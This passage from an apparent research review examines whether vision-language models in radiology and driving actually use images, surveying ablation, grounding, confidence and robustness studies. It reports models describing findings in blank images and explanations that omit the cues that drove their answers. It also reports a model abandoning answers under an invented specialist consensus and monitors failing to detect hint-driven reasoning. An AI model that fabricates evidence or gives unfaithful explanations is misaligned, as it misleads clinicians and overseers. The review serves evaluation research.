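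These two results are compatible. Suppose the margin is +1.5 for the original question and −1.5 for the rewording. Undoing 45% of the change would raise it to −0.15, so the answer would still be "no". In the same test on 158 cases without a flip, the margin moved by only 0.03 on average.

Switching the feature off for every question lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points. Switching off a different, similarly active feature left the flip rate at 15.4%, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of altering the model. This is good evidence that the feature causes some of the inconsistency, although a single feature at one layer explains only part of it.

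But the feature responds to the question and not to the radiograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about grounding. *PSF-Med* reports that after the feature was switched off, the share of answers that changed when the model received another patient's image rose from 30.8% to 32.4%, and it interprets this as a greater response to the image. The rise could also come from a more even mix of answers. Removing a feature that favours "no" should produce more "yes" answers. If "yes" had been the rarer answer, two randomly chosen patients would then be more likely to get different answers, even if the model read the images no better.

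### Following visual information through the model

The same kind of intervention can test a visual pathway directly. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used "attention knockout", which zeroes the attention weights from chosen tokens to the image tokens and leaves everything else unchanged. They measured how much this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy at counting objects in artificial scenes and in photographs.

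When the model answered immediately, blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered its accuracy, but blocking only the tokens after the question had no observable effect. The visual information had apparently already passed into the question's tokens. This may help explain why heatmaps based on the last text token are so poor, since they show a connection that the researchers could cut in this model without observably lowering accuracy. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking the image during its answer did lower accuracy.

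A second experiment tested whether the content of the image mattered. In each artificial scene, the model first said which quarter of the picture contained a particular object, then counted the objects of a certain colour in that quarter. While the model was writing its second answer, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored states of the image tokens with those from a picture in which some objects had different colours, which changed the correct count.

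More of the model's answers matched the count in the new picture when the swap came before the model had written down any of the other objects' colours, but not when it came after the model had written down the colours it needed. Swapping in states from the same picture reproduced the original output exactly, and recolouring an object in another quarter had no clear effect on accuracy, so disruption alone can't explain the result. The model's answers changed with the relevant visual content, and in the right direction, until the model had written that content down.

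This is the best case for internal evidence. An ordinary image edit can show that an answer depends on the colours, but not when the model stops needing the image or which tokens carry the information. These details matter for faithful reasoning because they suggest that the model may switch from relying on the picture to relying on its own description. Osaka and colleagues do not claim this, since the model might instead have already determined its answer by the time it finished the description.

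A result is harder to interpret when blocking a pathway doesn't reduce accuracy. The information may have reached the answer through another pathway, or some answers may have improved while others got worse, so Osaka and colleagues don't treat zero loss as proof that the model didn't use the image. The swap experiment also covered only one model and simple scenes whose contents the researchers fully controlled. To repeat it with the effusion assistant, an evaluator would need a second radiograph that differed only in the signs of fluid, the same edited image a black-box test requires.

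### Boxes that the model draws

An evaluator without white-box access can ask the model to mark the evidence. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 418 queries to ask several models to draw boxes around organs and abnormalities in medical images. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered.

GPT-5.5 did best, with an average overlap of 0.24 between its box and the target. The two medical models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, scored 0.07 and 0.05, worse than drawing the same box in the centre of every image (0.10). Small targets were especially hard. GPT-5.5's overlap fell from 0.44 for the largest quarter of targets to 0.06 for the smallest quarter. GPT-5.1 put the box in the wrong half of the image in 75% of the queries that named a side, while GPT-5.5 never did.

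When Chen and colleagues cropped images to the correct boxes and asked about the anatomy, all four models they tested became less accurate on questions with short fixed answers, by 0.9 to 18.0 points compared with the full image. They suggest that the models needed the surrounding anatomy. The unusual shape and scale of the cropped images may also have contributed, since the researchers didn't test crops of the same size from elsewhere in the images.

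In an experiment that bears more directly on certification, they trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same medical questions and answers. The first copy was trained only on these, the second was also trained to draw boxes with randomly shuffled coordinates, and the third was also trained to draw correct boxes.

| Extra training | Queries with a readable box | Average overlap | Accuracy on short fixed answers |
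|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 418 | – | 77.1% |
| Shuffled boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.02 | 79.7% |
| Correct boxes | not given | 0.39 | 78.4% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases. A model can answer well while drawing no boxes or meaningless ones, so a box is a separate output and not a record of how the model reached its answer. (About half of the images in the box test had also appeared in training, but the third copy's overlap was still 0.36 on the others.)

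A box can still be useful because an evaluator can check it. A radiologist can judge whether it surrounds the fluid. The evaluator can then erase what is inside the box and make the same edit elsewhere in the image to test whether the answer depends on the region the model marked.

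## Stated reasoning, confidence and resistance to challenge

During a shift, radiologists who use the effusion assistant can read its explanation, look at its confidence, and ask whether it is sure, but they can't erase fluid from a scan or inspect hidden states. If the explanation, the confidence, or the reply showed that an answer came from the radiograph, checking it would take much less effort than the tests described so far.

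### Explanations that describe the image

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether answers that come with visual descriptions depend on the image. They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each one with its real image, with a grey rectangle, and with an image from another question in the same benchmark (the "shuffled" condition). They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text and the other on images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reported matching accuracies for these three models, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

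The study's main measures are:

- **Visual reliance score:** accuracy with real images minus accuracy with shuffled images.
- **Image sensitivity:** the share of answers that differ between the real and the shuffled image.
- **Hallucinated visual reasoning rate:** the share of responses that make a visual claim and give the same answer for both images.

Software counted a visual claim when the explanation used words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" to add something that wasn't in the question. It did not check whether the claim was true.

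| Version | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity | Responses with visual claims | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 70% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved accuracy while weakening the use of images. The table supports this only weakly, and only for the version trained on images. That version answered nine more questions correctly out of 400, and the differences in visual reliance are well within sampling error. The clearest change is the fall in image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%.

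Even that fall may not be a loss. On VQA-RAD, one of the radiology benchmarks, training on images lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points. The paper attributes the higher score to better text shortcuts, but a shortcut that uses only the question would give the same answer with either image and add nothing to the score. Suppose all 100 questions were yes-or-no, so that every changed answer went from right to wrong or the reverse. Shuffling the images would then have spoiled 26 right answers and corrected 17 wrong ones for the original model, compared with 23 and 6 after training. Most of the fall in sensitivity would therefore come from fewer changes to answers that were wrong even with the correct image.

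On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, the version trained on text scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. This result is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the version's reliance score, −21 to +5 points, includes zero.

"Hallucinated" is too strong for the last measure. Two radiographs can both show an effusion, so even a perfect reader would sometimes count as hallucinating. It is fairer to compare responses with and without visual claims. The paper's figures for each benchmark imply that, for the three versions in the order of the table, shuffling left the answer unchanged in 55%, 54% and 61% of responses with a visual claim, and in 44%, 39% and 58% of those without one. Visual claims were clearly no sign that the answer depended on the image, though some kinds of question may prompt both visual claims and stable answers.

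In one example, the question "Is the liver normal?" belonged to an abdominal CT scan, but the shuffled image was a chest X-ray. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal. Asadi and colleagues likewise saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without an image.

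### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model's explanation can be accurate without being the reason for its answer. *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025) found an early sign of this. It calculated how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a piece of input over many combinations of the other pieces. For four older models with 7 billion parameters, text made up 85–97% of the total contribution to answers on a standard set of questions about photographs. When the same models wrote explanations, the text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, so the image mattered more for the explanation than for the answer.

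The 85% doesn't mean that language priors produced 85% of the answers. Even a perfect reader needs the question, since "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there a fracture?" can have different answers for the same radiograph. The gap between answers and explanations is more informative. As with probes, a correct description of the fluid shows that the assistant can detect it, but not that it used that information to answer.

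There is also evidence that written reasoning can influence an answer. When *Position, Not Provenance* inserted reasoning with one altered clinical detail as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med's answer matched the altered reasoning in 73.5% of eligible cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When it presented the same text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% and 55.9%. Harmless paraphrases presented as outside evidence changed only 1.7% and 2.8% of answers, so the altered clinical detail caused most of the effect. Both models followed changes to the side of the body least reliably, which is a concern when treatment depends on the side, such as when a doctor needs to drain a lung.

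This is a point in favour of explanations, but reasoning can determine an answer without coming from the image. A version of LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every radiograph in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. An assistant could write a stock phrase about a blunted angle and then answer "yes" because of that phrase.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning if text or image drove its answer. The models received maths problems that appeared entirely inside an image, along with a misleading hint in text, such as a professor's supposed answer. A second model then judged their reasoning. The judge did worse on models trained to reason at length, because their fluent explanations worked the hint into what looked like an analysis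 of the diagram. Shorter explanations from other models contradicted the diagram more openly. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original judge, so a stronger reader may not solve the problem.

The same study found that models often favoured their final answer before they began to reason or within the first few steps. In those cases, much of the later text may justify a choice the model had already made. But this varied between models. On one maths benchmark, the reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as they were allowed to use more of their reasoning.

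### Explanations that admit to a bad reason

A model that openly names a misleading influence isn't necessarily better at resisting it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without marks, it followed the marks 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention them. When the researchers also added a written hint for the wrong option, the model followed the cues 49 times, even though all but 6 of its explanations mentioned at least one cue.

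The model's explanations became more candid while its answers got worse. But of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with an explanation that named only the written hint and omitted the marks, although the marks alone had misled the model in most scenes.

Asking for evidence before the answer didn't reliably help either. In seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, it increased the number of answers that followed the misleading cue. It reduced that number in three and made no difference in two.

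### Why a confident answer may ignore the image

Many hospitals would want to send an AI system's uncertain answers to a radiologist. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the assistant gives "yes" a probability of p, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as the assistant becomes certain of either answer.

Suppose the hospital reviews every answer with an entropy above 0.5. One assistant ignores the radiograph but has learned how often "yes" is right for effusion questions, so it always gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Its entropy is 0.29, and every answer passes. Another assistant bases its answer on a slightly blunted angle in the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Its entropy is 0.88, so the hospital reviews the answer. The screen correctly flags the less certain answer but passes all the answers that ignored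 the image.

Language priors cause low entropy because they are strongest where the wording of a question has reliably predicted its answer. In the four-quadrant study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, for example, consistent answers that stayed the same without the image had lower average entropy than inconsistent answers that changed without it.

Better calibration doesn't solve this. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. The assistant that ignores the radiograph meets this standard if 95% of the patients have effusions.

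Lotfinia and colleagues compared confidence on correct answers that changed when they blacked out the region marked by a radiologist with confidence on those that stayed the same:

| Model | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Image-only classifier | 68.7% | 91.2% |

Confidence was lower on the answers that depended on the marked region. Language priors can't fully explain this, because the classifier, which receives no question, has the largest confidence gap. A simpler explanation is that a smaller change can reverse an answer close to the threshold between "yes" and "no". Some of the confident answers may also have rested on good evidence outside the marked region. High confidence therefore doesn't indicate that a model used the marked evidence, nor does it prove that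 the model ignored the image.

As with "yes" rates, pooling questions can make confidence look more informative than it is. In the same audit, the probabilities that a language model assigned to "yes" without receiving any radiographs had a pooled AUROC of 0.588 for separating positive from negative cases. Within each finding, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 because the question was the same for every case, so the pooled result came entirely from the model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to common findings.

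### Confidence that the model states in words

Some models also give a confidence score. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score responds to the model's own reasoning. They replaced the visual description in the reasoning and measured how much the probabilities of each possible score changed. The probabilities barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82–90% for a version trained to give better-calibrated scores.

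They then hid some or all of the reasoning from the model while it chose its confidence score. Average confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" didn't systematically lower confidence either.

These tests left the image in place, so a model that judged its confidence directly from the image could also have ignored changes to the description. The results show that stated confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, but they don't show whether the answer is grounded. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the calibrated model, gives more direct evidence of a grounding problem. It reviewed wrong answers with relatively high confidence and found that most involved things the model had misperceived or invented, while some came from prior assumptions that overrode the image.

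An evaluator with white-box access can try to build a better score. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a small probe to predict from a VLM's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. During training, they also ran each question with a black image. If c is the probe's confidence with the real image and c₀ its confidence with the black one, each correctly answered question added the penalty

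max(0, γ − (c − c₀))

The penalty disappears once the real image raises confidence by at least the margin γ. Across five VLMs, the probe separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.786, the highest of the eight methods compared.

This helps predict errors, but it only partly addresses grounding. The penalty applies to every correct answer, including those that a language prior produced, and the probe can reduce it by learning to recognise a black image. An answer about an ordinary radiograph could still score highly even if the model ignored the fluid. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the contrast as a proxy that they use to predict correctness, not a direct measure of grounding.

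### Asking "Are you sure?"

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers based on a medical image hold up better under questioning than guesses. It used 60 multiple-choice questions from Italy's state examination for physicians, each with an image and five options. A frontier model answered each question with the real image and with a white rectangle of the same size, and the researchers then challenged it for ten turns.

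In one version, they repeated a request to reconsider without giving any reason. In the other, they claimed that three independent specialists had agreed on a particular wrong or alternative answer. If resistance to challenge were a sign of grounding, the model should have given way more often with the blank image. These are the shares of answers that changed after the first challenge:

| Challenge | Questions compared | Real image | Blank image | Blank minus real (95% interval) |
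|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | 56 | 62.5% | 51.8% | −10.7 points (−20.9 to −0.1) |
| Invented consensus | 54 | 94.4% | 98.1% | +3.7 points (−2.9 to +12.5) |

When the challenge expressed only doubt, the model changed its answers more often with real images than with blank ones, the opposite of what a grounding test needs. The evidence for this difference is only borderline, since a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.11. When the challenge cited an invented consensus, the model nearly always changed its answer, so blank images could hardly raise the rate further. A second frontier model changed its answers much less often under the same pressure, but its rates on 38 questions were similar with real images (34.2%) and blank ones (36.8%), so its resistance didn't show whether it had an image either.

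When told of a consensus, the model usually switched once to the suggested answer and stayed there, averaging 1.9 changes over ten turns. When the challenge only expressed doubt, the model averaged 7.4 changes. It may have been reacting partly to being challenged repeatedly, so the first turn is the cleaner comparison.

The title's claim that stability is independent of visual grounding is stronger than these data support. To show that two rates are equivalent, researchers should set a margin in advance for how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. Felizzi and colleagues set no margin. Their one-sided 95% bounds rule out an increase of more than 10.5 points with blank images under the invented consensus, and any increase under bare doubt, but these bounds don't establish equivalence in both directions.

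A more basic difficulty is that showing a model the real image doesn't guarantee a grounded answer. In earlier tests, the model had consistently given the same correct answer with and without the image for 38 of the 60 questions. It may have relied on the written case description both times, in which case the experiment compared two ungrounded answers. The model was correct with the image but not without it on only four questions, and it abandoned all four correct answers at the first challenge, under both kinds of pressure. That is discouraging, but a sample of four is so small that the result is compatible with a true abandonment rate as low as about 40%.

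When given blank images, the model pointed out the missing image on 35 of the 60 questions before any challenge, but still answered 29 of those 35. On one question about an electrocardiogram, it reported that the image was empty and chose an answer anyway. When asked whether it was sure, it said it saw an irregular heart rhythm. Two turns later it said it had probably been trying to see something that wasn't there, then gave yet another answer. When it declined to answer at first, it also abandoned that refusal under pressure.

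Firmness also has the same flaw as consistency, since an assistant that always answered "yes" would never change its answer when challenged. For future work, Felizzi and colleagues suggest a better challenge, in which the evaluator makes a false claim about the image that the model could check. For the effusion assistant, an evaluator might say that the left costophrenic angle is blunted when it is sharp. Given the real radiograph, a grounded assistant should reject this claim, and given a blank one, it should say that it can't tell.

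### Explanations as a guide to further tests

The best defence of explanations is that they show people where to look. "There is an effusion because the right costophrenic angle is blunted" is much easier to check than "yes". A radiologist can look at the angle, and an evaluator can edit that part of the image and see whether the answer changes, as in explanation-driven counterfactual testing.

Part of this checking can be automated. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) separates a model's statements about what is in the image from the inferences it draws from them, and uses other VLMs to check each visual statement against the image. Rewriting the statements that failed this check reduced the rate of false visual claims and preserved the accuracy of the final answers. The explanation becomes a more trustworthy description of the image, but this doesn't show that the description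 produced the answer. The unchanged accuracy would be unsurprising if many answers didn't depend on the description.

This defence seems right, but it makes the explanation a source of hypotheses that the evaluator still has to test. Those hypotheses cover only the reasons the assistant mentions. If the assistant cites the blunted angle but relies on the chest drain, someone has to suspect the drain without help from the explanation and test it separately.

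## Two test programmes on driving models

Most of the tests so far come from separate studies of separate models, so it is hard to see what each test adds to the others. Two driving studies from 2026 make this easier to see because each ran several tests on the same models. In one, models answered yes-or-no questions about photographs of roads. In the other, models steered a vehicle in a simulator.

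Both programmes followed a warning from Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They used their benchmark, DriveBench, to test 12 VLMs on questions about road scenes with clear images, 15 kinds of degraded image, and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about what nearby vehicles and pedestrians were doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the clear images and 59.5% with the black ones. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models guessed from those clues.

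The images did not improve GPT-4o's score, though they may have changed some of its answers. Other models lost accuracy without them. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" whatever the picture showed.

### Yes-or-no questions about the road

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) added paraphrases, negated questions and versions of the same scene in different weather. It used 520 images: 248 dashcam photographs, 72 edited copies of them, and 200 frames from the front camera of a research car. Programs worked out the correct answers from existing labels, such as the weather, the time of day and the state of the traffic lights. This produced 26,788 question-answer pairs. The study tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which received extra training for the task.

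These are the results for questions about driving in bad weather, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right | Same answer to paraphrases | Accuracy on negated questions | Answers changed by new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 80.0 | 36.6 | 13.4 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
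| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 80.9 | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 52.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 73.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 32.6 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma had the same accuracy, but PaliGemma was about equally good at both kinds of question, while SmolVLM answered "no" to nearly three quarters of the questions. A driver who asked SmolVLM whether there was a hazard would often be wrongly told there was none.

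A bias like this can raise a model's score on an unbalanced test. Gangisetty and colleagues also asked about the positions and likely movements of road users at junctions. Judging by their figures, "no" was the right answer to about three quarters of these questions, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 75%. Only Qwen2.5-VL did better, at 78.8%. InternVL3 scored 72.1%, but it was right on 67.1% of the questions where the answer was "yes", all of which a model that always answered "no" would have got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore ranks always answering "no" above a model that could distinguish some cases.

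Gangisetty and colleagues also replaced each picture with a blank one. They report that models performed strongly without the pictures and often gave confident driving advice, but the main paper gives no accuracy figures for this test. The evidence that these models rely on language priors therefore comes mostly from the other tests.

### Stable under paraphrase, lost under negation

A model should keep its answer when a question is paraphrased and reverse it when the question is negated. If the answer to "Are headlights required?" is "yes", the answer to "Are headlights not required?" is "no". All six models usually kept their answers when the researchers reworded a weather question, but five of them scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on the negated versions.

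Suppose a model has accuracy a on the original questions and reverses its answer on a share s of the negated ones. If it is equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, then

negated accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

A model that always reverses its answer scores a, and one that ignores the word "not" scores 1 − a. For Moondream, ignoring "not" would give 39.9%, close to its actual 36.6%. LLaVA-OV's 44.2% implies that it reversed about 40% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-VL's 73.4% implies about 95%. An accurate model that reverses its answers only some of the time can therefore score near chance without guessing.

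Combining paraphrase and negation tests can reveal a model that responds only to the topic of a question, such as headlights in fog. Such a model will keep its answer when the question is paraphrased, which looks like a strength, but it will also keep its answer when the question is negated, which is an error. Always answering "yes" would score about 54% on the negated weather questions, higher than five of the six models scored.

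Even so, negation tests whether a model interprets the question correctly, which it can do without using the image. A model that answered from base rates would still reverse its answers correctly if it could process "not". Qwen2.5-VL's good score is therefore not evidence that it used the images, and LLaVA-OV may have detected the fog despite its poor score. Qwen2.5-VL also handled negation less well in the junction questions, where its accuracy on negated versions was 56.8%.

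### A changed answer can be the wrong change

For the weather test, Gangisetty and colleagues took 24 clear daytime scenes and made a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each. They measured how often a model's answer differed between the original and the edited scene. PaliGemma's answers changed most often (39.3%) and Moondream's least often (13.4%). Gangisetty and colleagues treat a higher rate as better visual grounding.

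Moondream's low rate is a reasonable warning sign, but a high rate isn't clearly good. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would change 50% of them, a higher rate than any of the six models. A model that read every image perfectly would change its answer only when the weather mattered to the question. For example, fog may change the answer to whether the driver should turn on the headlights, but it shouldn't change the answer to whether there is a traffic light.

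Suppose the right answer changes in 40 of 100 pairs. One model changes its answer correctly in 30 of those 40 and keeps it in the other 60. A second model changes its answer in 30 of the 60 pairs where it should stay the same, and in none of the 40. Both have a change rate of 30%, even though all of the second model's changes are wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to score the two groups of pairs separately and, where the answer should change, check that the new answer is right. That should be feasible here, because the programs that computed the original answers from the weather label could be rerun with "clear" replaced by "foggy". People would still have to check the edits, since heavy fog can hide a pedestrian.

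Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, show that a change rate can be misleading without a control. They trained small VLMs on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a random piece of background. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% of cases, respectively. Masking the cause had no more effect than masking background, although the first figure alone would suggest that the model relied on the hazard. People who took the same test changed their decisions much more often when the cause was masked than when something else was.

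The size of a change is no better a guide. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from the input of Alpamayo 1, a model that predicts a car's path. For the 360 objects whose removal shifted the path most, the size of the shift had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether the path moved closer to the human driver's or further away. That comparison is also flawed, because the human was driving in the original scene. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, braking is no longer the right response once the pedestrian has been erased.

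### A car that always slows down

In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found that judging a model by how it drives, rather than by its answers, creates another difficulty. Much of their work used highway-env, a simple simulator that draws a road and its traffic from above. At each step a VLM received the picture and chose one of five actions: left, right, straight, slow or stop. The models were "zero-shot" controllers, meaning nobody had trained them for this task.

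Before judging the VLMs, the researchers ran policies that used no pictures, with 32 episodes for each:

| Policy | Distance | Reward | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "slow" | 514 m | 19.6 | 3.1% |
| Scripted controller | 445 m | 16.3 | 37.5% |
| Random actions | 339 m | 12.1 | 78.1% |
| Always "straight" | 146 m | 5.1 | 100% |

The scripted controller received the exact positions of the other vehicles and still did worse than a policy that received no input. The controller was a weak baseline, since it tended to drive straight on at high speed, which caused crashes. The simulator also has no true stop, so a policy that keeps choosing "slow" still travels a long way. But the result means that a VLM can get an excellent driving score by learning only to drive cautiously. Qwen3.5-9B chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 episodes.

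A good planner can hide the same weakness. In another experiment, Gemma 4 chose a manoeuvre every second and a conventional planner carried it out. The vehicle reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs, whether Gemma 4 received the normal picture or a mirrored one. It reached the goal in 14 runs with random manoeuvres and in 24 when the instruction was always "left". None of these runs ended in a crash, because the planner got the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator.

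More realistic benchmarks can also give high scores to planners that don't use live camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planning from the car's own speed and status could match planning with cameras on the usual measures. Later benchmarks made this harder, but Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found another shortcut. They replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which could include the road layout but not the current traffic. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with its cameras. It drove more cautiously, which helped it avoid cars it couldn't see during the four-second test. On Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and updates the scene as the car moves, the drop in performance was much larger.

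### Eight inputs for every frame

To find out whether the VLMs used the picture, de Curtò and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gave each model eight versions of the input:

| Input | What a comparison with the real frame can reveal |
|---|---|
| Real frame | The reference answer |
| Same frame again | The noise floor |
| Grey rectangle | Whether an ordinary picture makes a difference |
| Random pixels | Whether the content makes a difference |
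| Another frame from the same scenario | Whether this particular frame matters |
| A frame from another scenario | Whether the type of scene matters |
| No image | What the prompt produces alone |
| Reflected frame | Whether left and right follow the picture |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 shows why one replacement isn't enough. It output "slow" for 142 of 144 real frames and "stop" for every grey rectangle, every set of random pixels and every prompt without an image. Its action therefore changed every time a grey rectangle replaced a real frame, which gave it the highest possible score for image dependence. But its action barely varied between real frames, so it apparently used nothing in the picture except the presence of a road.

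Kimi-K3's results show why the test needs a repeated frame. The model's action differed between the real frame and the grey rectangle in 77.1% of cases, but it also differed in 79.2% of cases when the model received the same real frame twice. Without the second figure, the first would suggest strong dependence on the image. Subtracting the 79.2% noise floor leaves −2.1 percentage points, and the researchers classify the model as random with respect to the picture.

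The subtraction rightly removes the evidence that 77.1% seemed to provide, but it doesn't prove that the picture had no effect. Suppose a model picks one of the five actions at random when given a real frame and always picks "stop" when given a grey one. Its answers to the same real frame would differ 80% of the time when the test was repeated, and its answers to real and grey frames would also differ 80% of the time. Subtracting one rate from the other would give zero, even though the picture changed the model's behaviour. The fuller correction described earlier, which also repeats the grey frame, would avoid this problem.

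In a separate statistical test, Kimi-K3's mix of actions did vary with the type of input (p < 0.0001), and in an earlier run the difference after subtraction was 16 points. The safer conclusion is that the model was useless as a controller, because it rarely repeated a decision about the same road, but that the picture may have influenced its decisions somewhat. De Curtò and colleagues also warn that the randomness may come from the settings that made the model's answers readable rather than from the model itself.

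Qwen2.5-VL-72B did much better. It almost always repeated its answer to the same frame, and its actions followed the distance to the vehicle ahead, with medians of 5.0 m for "stop", 26.8 m for "slow" and 33.2 m for "left". This is good evidence that the model used the picture to judge distance, at least with this prompt. When the researchers added examples to the prompt, the model gave one action 96% of the time. A warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating themselves had nearly the same effect (93%), so a claim about the model would have to specify the prompt.

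### Reflecting the road

If "left" means the left lane, reflecting the road should turn "left" into "right". The road runs horizontally in these pictures, so the researchers flipped each frame from top to bottom, which swaps the lanes without changing the direction of travel or the distances.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "left" on 50 of the original frames. On the mirrored versions of those frames, it chose "slow" 25 times, "left" 24 times and "stop" once. It never chose "right" for any input. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that it used "left" to mean something like "the road is clear, go around". Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner, the other model whose actions followed distance to some extent, chose a direction on 13 frames and also reversed none of them. None of the other seven inputs had revealed this failure.

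Reflection tests assume that the driving rules are symmetrical. If both neighbouring lanes are free and the rule is to overtake on the left, "left" can be correct for both the original image and its reflection. The evaluator should use scenes in which only one side is open, or state a rule for choosing a side. The number of answer options also matters. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) notes that with only two options, any changed answer is the opposite one, so an accidental change looks the same as a correct one.

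A model can also get a high reflection score when few of its decisions actually test reflection. In a second experiment, six locally run models received enlarged pictures with a legend, a 10-metre ruler and fixed distance thresholds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.872 for "action equivariance" on 288 pairs of original and reflected frames. But the correct action stays the same after reflection for "slow", "stop" and "straight", so a model that always chose "slow" would score 1.000. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made only one directional decision that the researchers could test, and failed to reverse that decision for the reflected frame. It also misjudged the distance ahead by an average of 54 m and crashed in all 12 episodes.

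It is more useful to report the share of directional decisions that swap correctly, together with the number of such decisions. Ministral 3 had the highest share of the six models, at 13.4% of 112 decisions.

### A program that could read the pictures

Missing information in the pictures, or software that corrupted them, could explain such poor results. To rule out both explanations, the researchers wrote a positive control, an ordinary program that received only the picture and measured the road from its pixels. It estimated 274 distances to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 9 cm, used all five actions, and reversed all ten of its directional decisions correctly.

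So the drawings contained the information, and the test could detect a controller that used it. The task may still have been hard for a VLM, because the program was tailored to one simulator's drawings, while VLMs learn mostly from other kinds of images. The program crashed in two of 12 episodes, whereas four of the six VLMs crashed in only one each. Ranking the controllers by crashes would have put the program, which measured distances almost perfectly, below a model that nearly always chose "slow".

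### Detecting hazards by vote

The models' failure to steer didn't mean that they had seen nothing. Gemma 4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B were fairly good at recognising when another vehicle was dangerously close. De Curtò and colleagues combined them into a hazard detector:

1. Each model judged the original frame and its reflection, giving four votes. Reflection doesn't change the distance ahead, so all four should agree.
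2. The researchers used 16 labelled frames to choose these two models out of six and to set the rule that two votes were enough to report a hazard.
3. They fixed both choices and tested the detector on the other 272 frames.

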